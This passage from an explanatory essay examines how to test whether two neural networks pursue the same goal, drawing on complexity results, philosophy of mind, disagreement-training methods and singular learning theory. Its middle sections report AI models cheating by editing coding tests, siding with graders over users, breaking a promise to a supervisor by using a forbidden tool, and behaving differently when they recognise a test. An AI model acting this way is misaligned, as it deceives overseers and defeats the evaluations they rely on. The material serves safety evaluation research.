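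Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth for every pair of networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks differ by at least ε on some input in a given set is NP-complete. A developer who has the right on-off pattern can confirm the disagreement quickly, but no known algorithm always finds such a pattern efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none can. Teuber and colleagues repaired a step in the proof and also showed that finding an input on which two networks rank different answers first is just as hard.

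Small networks can be hard to check too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even checking whether the output stays below a given limit is hard in a similar sense. These results are about the worst case. Some pairs of networks are easier to compare, and engineers who compare a network with a trimmed copy of itself use methods that rely on the similarity between the two.

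Cryptographic results imply, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain differences between two models just by querying them. A single input can show that two models differ, but no practical amount of testing or analysis can show that two large models behave the same on every input.

### Differences on meaningless inputs

The main objection to comparing all inputs is that hardly any two networks would have the same goal, because almost any two differ on some meaningless input. This would be true even if we could check every input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static. To count as having the same goal, two networks that read handwritten digits perfectly would have to give the same answer to every one of these images, although nothing in their training concerned static. Even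 D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 often disagreed on ordinary photographs, so it is unrealistic to expect agreement on all possible images.

This objection can be made exact for tanh networks. Grohs and Trödler show that, degenerate cases aside, two tanh networks with the same architecture have identical outputs everywhere only if one can be turned into the other by reordering neurons within hidden layers or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of individual neurons. If having the same goal required identical outputs on all possible inputs, almost any training step that changed the weights, however slightly, would therefore give the model a new goal.

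One reply is to include only inputs that the world or an adversary could produce. A robot's camera will never record most possible patterns of static, so we can ignore whether two models disagree on them. Conformance testing has a similar problem, in which the tester may use only some input sequences.

Adversarial inputs limit how much this restriction helps. An attacker can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The same change may not fool another network, so two networks that treat every natural photograph alike can still differ on images that somebody could produce. For a public chatbot, the restriction excludes almost nothing, because anyone can enter any text that fits within the length limit. For a robot, applying the restriction requires predicting what attackers can do, and avoiding such predictions was a large part of the case for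 comparing all inputs.

Another reply is to count only differences in what the models pursue. Suppose two agents trained on CoinRun are shown a screen of static, and one jumps while the other runs left. The screen shows no coin and no wall, so the difference isn't evidence that one agent pursues coins and the other pursues the end of the level. If the coin is moved to a new place in a level, and one agent collects it while the other runs past, their goals do seem to differ. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also excludes behaviour that fits no goal.

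This is the better reply for someone who wants to compare goals, because it rules out most meaningless inputs without having to predict which inputs the model will receive. It is not enough for someone who wants to prevent disasters, because a model that deletes a company's files after receiving gibberish does harm even if it isn't pursuing anything. The reply also assumes that knowing a model's output on every input would be enough to tell what the model was pursuing, which some philosophers deny.

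### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* reviews older arguments that behaviour does not determine what someone feels or wants. If they are right, comparing two systems on all possible inputs is too coarse a test, because the systems could behave identically in every situation and still differ in mind. A person in pain with ordinary preferences could behave the same way as a person without pain who desperately wants to seem in pain. Similarly, an assistant that wanted to help people could respond to every input the same way as one that only wanted to look helpful, provided the second always believed that someone was watching.

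Block thought these arguments did not settle the case of intelligence, since it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so. Block set out to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This standard covers all possible inputs, not only the questions that a judge happens to ask.

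Block's counterexample is a machine that holds a typed conversation lasting an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time. A large team of programmers lists every string in which one party's side of the conversation is sensible, perhaps by working out what an imaginary person would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence in that string. After the person replies, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

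Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. A creature whose eyes sent its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures could have only finitely many experiences in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each series, so a robot that looked up its responses in that list could act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

The same construction works for goals. A table could list every possible view of every maze up to a certain size, with the next move towards the door beside each one. Its outputs would match those of an agent that plans a route to the door. The table and the planner have the same goal on the behavioural reading of goals, but on the mechanistic reading only the planner has one. Block accepts that Martians with internal processes quite different from ours could be intelligent. In his view, only some kinds of process,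 such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out.

A serious objection is that such a table could never exist. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences would then have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a claim about the concept of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including impractical ones. A defender of the behavioural standard could instead add a requirement to the definition that a system avoid this exponential growth in possibilities, which is how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence. Block replies that the definition would then depend on how a system works inside, as his argument was meant to show.

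Block's answer works for a dispute about concepts, but the reply about size is stronger for trained networks. A network with a trillion weights cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it responds sensibly to all of them, it must compute most of its responses. The limit on size does not rule out every odd mechanism, though. Block also imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It would need no enormous table, but Block still doubts that it would be intelligent.

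Hanoch Ben-Yami gave a different reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but traces this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The machine resembles a suitor reciting love poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. This reply defends judging intelligence by behaviour, if behaviour includes where the words come from. It does not help anyone who compares models by their outputs, because a record of inputs and outputs does not show where the outputs came from.

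Block's gap between same behavior and same computation hardly arises for two tanh networks with the same architecture. Grohs and Trödler's result implies that such networks carry out the same computation, with the neurons rearranged, if they agree exactly on all inputs and neither is degenerate. The gap can still arise between systems with different designs, such as a planner and a lookup table, or between networks that agree only approximately.

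### Kripke's argument about rules

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises another doubt, which Verheggen summarises in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to add 68 and 57. The obvious answer is 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past calculation fits both functions. So far, the puzzle resembles underspecification, with the past sums as training data and 68 + 57 as a distinguishing input.

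Kripke rejects the natural answer that the person meant plus because they would have said 125 if anyone had asked. That answer appeals to dispositions, meaning what someone would do in each possible situation, so it corresponds to comparing models on all possible inputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* divides the objections into finitude, systematic error and normativity. The first is that some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them. The second is that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition. The third is that the meaning of "plus" determines what a person ought to say, and a disposition only concerns what they will say.

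*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke applied the argument to machines. Every physical calculator has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so none gives the correct product for every pair of numbers. Burgess invents "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. No calculation anyone will ever do can show whether a machine is multiplying or nultiplying.

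A model's mistakes create the same ambiguity about its goal. Suppose an agent reaches the door in every maze with up to 400 squares and wanders at random in larger ones. One observer says the agent wants to reach the door in every maze but cannot solve large ones. Another says it wants to reach the door only in small mazes. They could agree about its behaviour on every possible input and still disagree about its goal, because the behaviour does not show which actions are mistakes.

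The usual reply is that a machine is multiplying if it would always give the correct product with unlimited memory and no faults. As Burgess explains it, Kripke objects that a fault exists only relative to a program. A machine that returns zero for very large numbers is faulty if its program is multiplication, but works perfectly if its program is nultiplication. We would therefore have to know the program before we could say what the machine does without faults. The designers' intentions determine the program of a manufactured calculator but not of a trained network, because nobody wrote the rule the network follows.

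Idealisation is more useful to someone who can look inside the machine. A machine that adds one digit at a time can add longer numbers by repeating the same steps, while one that computes quus needs an extra part to compare its inputs with 57. If engineers find no such part, and extra memory lets the machine add longer numbers correctly, addition is the better explanation. Kripke could object that calling these "the same steps" already assumes one interpretation of the machine. That objection matters for proving which rule the machine follows, but an engineer who only wants to know which explanation is more likely can reasonably rely on this evidence. The evidence comes from inspecting and changing the mechanism rather than from a list of the machine's outputs.

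## Testing whether two models pursue the same goal

To test whether two models pursue the same goal, the tester first names the candidate goals and states what has to agree. This should happen before there are any results, because someone who has already seen how the models behave can usually find a goal, a set of inputs or a tolerance that makes them look alike. The tester then finds inputs on which the goals require different behaviour, trains several copies if possible, measures the disagreement and reports it with the conditions of the test.

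### Naming the goals and setting the standard

Suppose a company has trained a new version of a coding assistant and wants to know whether it pursues the same goal as the old one. Each version's goal might be "write the code the user wants", "make the tests pass" or "write whatever the automatic grader rewards". For each pair of goals, the tester can look for inputs on which the two call for different code. For example, a task with a faulty test separates the first two goals, because the code the user wants would fail the test. Either version's actual goal may be missing from this list, so the tester should also record behaviour that fits none of the listed goals.

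Next, the tester decides what has to match. Two good programs can differ in every line, so to compare goals, the tester should record what each assistant achieved, such as whether it reported the faulty test or wrote code to satisfy it. If the company only wants a compressed copy to behave like the original, comparing outputs is simpler and stricter.

The choice of inputs depends on what the company will do with the answer. Training inputs may be enough for a copy that will do exactly the same work. A public release calls for samples of the expected use, plus a search for the worst cases if a single conflict could be disastrous. The tolerance should depend on the number of uses and how much harm a conflict would do. If the company expects ten million uses and could accept ten serious conflicts, the tolerance is one in a million. For differences in coding style, it could be 1% or more.

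### Building distinguishing inputs

One way to build a distinguishing input is to start from a familiar situation and change it as little as possible. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest change to an observed history that makes two candidate models disagree. A small change leaves a model's abilities and beliefs mostly as they were, so any difference in behaviour is more likely to come from its goal. If a small change is enough to make the candidates disagree, their agreement is fragile, because ordinary use could easily produce the same change.

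The tester should check separately that each model can do what each goal requires. An assistant that cannot recognise a faulty test even when asked to look for one will not report the fault, whatever its goal is.

The hard part is knowing what to change in the input. An input that distinguishes the two goals well needs few runs. Suppose an assistant that serves the user would report the fault in 90% of runs, and one that only aims to pass the tests would report it in 10%. Each report then multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by nine, so reports in three independent runs multiply them by 729.

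### Training models to disagree

To help with this search, researchers can train a set of models that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, then look at where they disagree. An early example, *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), used images made of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label, so a model could rely on any of them. In each of four test sets, only one picture indicated the correct label.

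Their method penalises models for responding to the same features. A model's input gradient, ∇f(x), records how its output changes as each pixel changes. For each pair of models f and g, the penalty is

cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. On its own, this penalty led models to rely on different isolated pixels, and even 32 models were far too few to find the other pictures. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps each model sensitive to the ways in which natural images vary. This also excludes most of the meaningless differences that make a comparison on all possible inputs so strict.

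The table shows accuracy on the four test sets. The middle row gives the best of eight models for each test set, after some further tuning.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| Eight models trained to differ | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Directly on test-type data | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training found only the digit rule, although four different rules fit the data. Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 12 classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images. The best classifier in each set averaged 81.6% accuracy on images from new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals did not predict which classifier would do best, so picking it still required labelled images from the new ones.

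The number of labels can be small. *Diversify and Disambiguate* trains several classifiers to make statistically independent predictions on new data, then chooses among them. According to *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), picking the best of N classifiers with probability at least 1 − δ takes

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best two. With two classifiers and δ = 0.05, that is 36 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and 877 if it is 10.

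*Agree to Disagree* (2022) instead trains the models to disagree as much as possible on new data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, point out that both approaches make an assumption about how often the underlying rules conflict on that data. Maximal disagreement suits rules that always conflict, and independence typically suits rules that conflict half the time. Their method, ACE, needs only a minimum rate of conflict, and trains models to disagree on the inputs where they already disagree most. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE did better than the other methods when the rules conflicted on 10% of inputs. With the minimum set at 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more but poorly below that. The tester therefore still has to estimate how often the rules conflict.

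Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also learn to disagree about unrelated features. Training more models may not help. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports experiments in which using more diverse models did not remove the method's weaknesses.

A search may find little disagreement between two models because the search method is poor. Many methods train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree on new data. Gradient descent can't directly optimize the number of disagreements because that number changes in jumps, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that a critic can perform optimally on existing substitutes without maximizing the true disagreement.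 Their corrected substitute found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

Even a successful search shows only that several rules fit the training data. To find out which rule a given model follows, the tester has to run it on the inputs where the trained models disagreed.

### Changing what a model believes

For some pairs of goals, it is hard to write an input that would distinguish them. An assistant that does what its developers intend acts the same as one that does what its grader rewards whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The tester could state a different grading rule in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the rule or may recognise that it is being tested.

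Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs instead. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure is

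R(grader prefers it, users do not) − R(users prefer it, grader does not).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, the company's leadership or a fictional European law replaced the users.

The test requires the two preferences to conflict. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that other parties shared it. A model whose goal was to please users would then also have adopted the grader's style. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could have copied that behaviour without pursuing rewards.

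Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model did and the extra training was too weak to reverse that preference.

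They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

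| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks more honest in the last column but less honest in the other, so a tester who saw only one column would miss the reversal. The difference between the columns shows how much each checkpoint's honesty depended on its belief about the grader.

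The method also detected a difference in models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The copy's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, similar training raised the gap from 2 points to 15.

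These results concern fine-tuned copies, so they apply to the original models only if the documents changed nothing but the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. The documents may also have made one party more persuasive than another, though that would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the documents. The evidence of a trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

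### Training several copies

A tester who wants to know whether two particular models have the same goal can compare just those two. Testing whether a training procedure reliably produces a goal takes more than one model, so the tester should retrain with different random seeds.

A few copies give only weak evidence. Even if five out of five copies pursue the intended goal, the procedure could still produce another goal in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. If 10% of runs fail, a tester needs 29 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Training that many is feasible for small models and short fine-tuning runs, but rarely for fully training a large language model.

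*Perturb and Correct* (2026) describes a way to produce variants with less compute. It randomly changes weights in a trained network's hidden layers, then adjusts the following layer to restore nearly the same internal values on familiar data. The variants agree where those data constrain them but can disagree elsewhere. Because they all come from one trained model, they do not show how often a new training run would produce each behaviour.

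### Counting disagreements in random samples

Random samples let a tester estimate an upper limit on how often two models disagree without guessing where they differ. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence limit on p, which is about 3/n. If 3,000 samples show no disagreement, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows about 10,000 disagreements in ten million uses.

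The limit rises with each disagreement the tester finds.

| Disagreements in 3,000 samples | Upper limit on the rate | Possible disagreements in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 57,000 |

The calculation assumes that the tester notices every disagreement. If an automatic check catches only half of them, finding none in 3,000 samples gives a limit of 0.2%. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester should also measure how often each model disagrees with itself on the same input.

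In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each sample by estimating the probability p that a query would produce a bad output, instead of recording whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

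For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 2,400 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average (2.4 on the same scale). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34%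 for the new method. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000 with the new method, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these questions, its average error in forecasting the highest probability of the misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

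A tester could forecast how often each model will take an action that only one of the candidate goals recommends. The errors in the chemical and biological tests were large enough that a twofold difference between the two forecasts would mean little, but a thousandfold difference would be worth investigating. The tester must also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

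*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a rare harmful output to a single query. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 ordinary samples. The paper's method instead takes samples from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This gives estimates of probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

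### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

These calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in the test as it would in use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Højmark and colleagues found the same problem when they openly stated what users and graders preferred. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice, so its answer looked like loyalty to users but came from an interest in reward.

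Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a definition of equivalence for this situation. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, together with the records it can produce. A hypothesis θ describes how a model would behave in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E when

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D,

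where P_θ(D) is the probability that testing a model described by θ produces the record D. If the procedure records only scores, two models can be equivalent under it even though their outputs differ.

Santos-Grueiro then proves that no test using E can tell two hypotheses apart if the test covers finitely many interactions, models can respond to signs that distinguish the test from ordinary use, and the two hypotheses agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. Under the theorem, passing a test establishes only that the model belongs to the set of models that would pass. The theorem does not show that any particular model behaves differently outside tests, or how likely training is to produce one that does. Santos-Grueiro also rejects the interpretation that behavioural tests are uninformative.

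The theorem concerns one fixed procedure, so a better procedure may separate the same two hypotheses. In Santos-Grueiro's example, agents cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent always avoids the lava, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three behave the same way in the test. Adding layouts without guardrails would separate the first agent from the others. If two hypotheses differ in some situation, a behavioural test can separate them as long as the tester can reproduce that situation without giving any sign of a test.

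Removing such signs limits how much behaviour can change. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal. Let V be the total variation between the model's actions in tests and in use. If tests and use are equally likely, Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I), with I measured using natural logarithms.

If the observations reveal nothing about the situation, V is zero. If they identify the situation in 1% of cases and reveal nothing in the rest, I is about 0.007 and the bound on V is 0.12, well above the true maximum of 0.01. If the observations always identify the situation, the bound allows any difference.

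Realistic inputs are valuable even when they are no harder than artificial ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids most signs of a test. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, what remains is to replay enough conversations and use a sensitive enough method to find misbehaviour in them. A tester can also present the same task with and without an obvious sign of a test. If the model's choices change, its results in recognisable tests are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

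### Evidence from inside the model

When two candidate goals predict the same behaviour on every input a tester can produce, internal evidence may still favour one of them. A model's written reasoning is the easiest internal evidence to check, but it is incomplete. In tests of two o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in only 30–32% of transcripts, though 39–42% contained actions aimed at the grader.

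They also summarise evidence from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Simple classifiers could tell from Claude Fable 5's activations whether an environment was easy or hard to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

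The last result is the most useful for comparing goals. A classifier shows only that the activations contain some information, but if changing a representation changes the model's behaviour, the model is using it. If suppressing the grader representation changed one model's choices but not another's, that would be evidence of different goals even if the two had behaved alike in every test. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the second model might represent the grader in a way the researchers had missed. As Santos-Grueiro says, nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a habit that holds only in some settings.

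### Reporting the result

A report should state what the tester compared, how they collected the inputs, the tolerance, the number of samples and model copies, and whether the models could have recognised the test. It should also separate the results of random sampling from those of deliberate searches. Random samples can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often the models disagree across the distribution sampled, but a search that finds no disagreement gives no such limit. The report should therefore describe what the search covered.

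For the coding assistants, the report might include two results. The two versions made the same choice on all 3,000 requests sampled from last month's use, so the rate of disagreement on such requests is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. On 50 tasks with a faulty test, the old version reported the fault 45 times and the new version 20 times, although both could find it when asked. The company could then treat the versions as equivalent for last month's requests at a tolerance of 0.1%, but not for work in which faulty tests are common.

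## How the choice of inputs changes the measured complexity of a goal

In the four-input example, a goal's simplicity was the share of all policies that count as pursuing it. This measure treats every policy as equally likely, but in a neural network some functions come from far more weight settings than others. Researchers therefore measure the region of weight space where the network's behaviour, on a chosen set of inputs, stays within a tolerance of a reference policy that pursues the goal.

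Measuring the region also requires a probability distribution over weights, often the one used to initialize training. The region's volume V is the probability that a network with weights drawn from that distribution falls inside the region, and the goal's complexity is −log₂ V bits. If V is 1/1,024, the complexity is 10 bits. Under a worst-case comparison, adding inputs can only remove networks from the region, so the goal's complexity can increase but not decrease.

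Volume may also affect what training finds. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, discuss the "volume hypothesis" that training tends to find the low-loss solutions that take up the most weight space. They cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior probability for each function, here the share of random networks that compute it, and updates it according to how well the function fits the data.

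In an experiment of this kind, a "function" has to mean a network's outputs on a finite test set. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ functions, and two networks that differ only on a 101st image count as the same function. Adding that image to the test set can split each function into two and divide its volume between them.

### The learning coefficient and the free energy

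The region shrinks as the tolerance ε does. Suppose it contains all weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε its volume is

V(ε) ≈ k·ε^λ,

where k is a constant and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (The exact rule can also include a power of log(1/ε).) Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accordingly describe λ as the number of bits it takes to specify weights that are closer to the best ones by half. The table gives some simple cases.

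| Loss near its minimum | Weights with loss up to ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², where w₂ has no effect | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

At a tolerance of 0.0001, a loss of w² stays within the tolerance on an interval of length 0.02, and a loss of w⁴ on an interval of length 0.2. A lower λ means that more of the surrounding weights do nearly as well. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of AXRP, Murfet describes a loss that has ten weights but is a sum of only eight squares. Two of the weights don't affect the loss, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

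The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which uses λ to describe Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. Its central result concerns the free energy Fₙ of a region. To calculate it, one averages, over the prior, the probability that the weights in the region give to n training examples, and takes minus the logarithm. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the result, which for large n and without the smaller terms is

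Fₙ ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss of the region's best weights. A Bayesian learner gives each region a probability proportional to exp(−Fₙ). If two regions fit the data equally well and their values of λ differ by 1/2, the learner favours the lower one by a factor of about √n, apart from a constant. After 10,000 examples that factor is 100.

A region with slightly higher loss can still have higher posterior probability at smaller n if its λ is lower. If its loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 5, it remains more probable until n reaches about 55,000. After that, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in λ.

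L and the learning coefficient λ both depend on the distribution of the data. L is an average over that distribution, and λ describes how quickly the average rises as the weights move away from their best values. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) write the learning coefficient of a program M as λ(M, q), where q is the distribution of its inputs.

They study programs that a computer may misread. For each entry i in a program's code and each input x, gᵢ(x) is the number of ways that misreading only that entry would make the output wrong. The curvature of the loss in the directions of entries i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over inputs x drawn from q. (Strictly, this is the curvature of a simpler function with the same λ.) Suppose a maze program has a separate instruction for blue doors. The entries in that instruction add curvature only once q includes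 blue doors, because misreading them never changes the output while every door in q is red.

Murfet and Troiani also show that two programs with the same outputs can have different learning coefficients (λ). For example, a program that corrects its own errors can have a flatter loss around it than one that does not. Even with the inputs fixed, λ therefore describes one way of producing the behaviour, and the same behaviour may occur in several regions with different values of λ.

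### Behavioural loss and finite tolerance

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks with equal loss can compute different functions. The learning coefficient of the training loss is therefore not by itself a count of networks that behave alike. It is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, and training often stops before reaching one.

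Their solution is to replace the training loss with the behavioural loss relative to a reference network with weights w*:

L_B(w) = the average of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖² over the inputs x in a set D.

The reference network always has a behavioural loss of zero, so it is at a minimum even if its training was incomplete. Another network has a behavioural loss of zero only if its outputs match the reference's on every input in D. This condition is stricter than having the same training loss, so λ is at least as high for the behavioural loss as for the training loss.

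Bushnaq and colleagues take D, the set of inputs, to be the training data. If the coin is always at the right end of the level in training, two CoinRun agents that act alike on those levels have a behavioural loss of zero relative to each other, even if they act differently when the coin is elsewhere. But the formula works for any set of inputs, including levels with the coin in other places.

A further difficulty is that λ describes the limit in which the tolerance goes to zero, where even a trivial difference between two networks counts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance,

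λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. In their example, a single weight w has the loss b²w² + w⁴, where b is small. If b is 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. At tolerances well above that value, the fourth power dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4. Well below it, the square dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/2.

They call 2λ(ε), calculated from the behavioural loss, the network's effective parameter count. How to choose the tolerance ε remains an open problem. For a set of models trained with different seeds, they suggest setting it to about the size of the variation between seeds.

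### A model with two possible goals

A network with only two weights, a and c, is enough to show how the inputs and the tolerance affect the result. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = a²x₁ + c·x₂.

Suppose an agent uses this output to score its possible actions. The input x₁ measures how far an action takes the agent towards the coin, and x₂ measures how far it takes the agent towards the right end of the level. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. An agent with a² = 1 and c = 0 pursues only the coin, and one with a = 0 and c = 1 pursues only the right end.

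In training the coin is always at the right end, so x₁ = x₂, and the correct score is their common value. The training loss is (a² + c − 1)², which is zero for every pair of weights on the curve a² + c = 1. Allowing a loss of up to ε widens the curve into a strip that extends √ε on either side in the c direction, so λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve. On the training inputs, pursuing the coin, the right end or any mixture of the two is therefore the same goal and has the same complexity.

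Now compare the agents on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are independent. The behavioural loss relative to an agent with weights a₀ and c₀ is

(a² − a₀²)² + (c − c₀)².

Near the coin agent with a = 1, this is approximately 4(a − 1)² + c², a sum of two squares, so λ = 1. Near the right-end agent it is a⁴ + (c − 1)², so λ = 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The right-end agent has the lower λ because the model depends on a², which barely changes when a is near zero.

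These values do not imply that training on independent inputs would produce the right-end agent. If the correct score on those inputs were x₁, the right-end agent would have a loss of 2, and training would soon rule it out. The difference in λ matters when training has ruled out neither goal and someone wants to know how much of the remaining weight space each one occupies.

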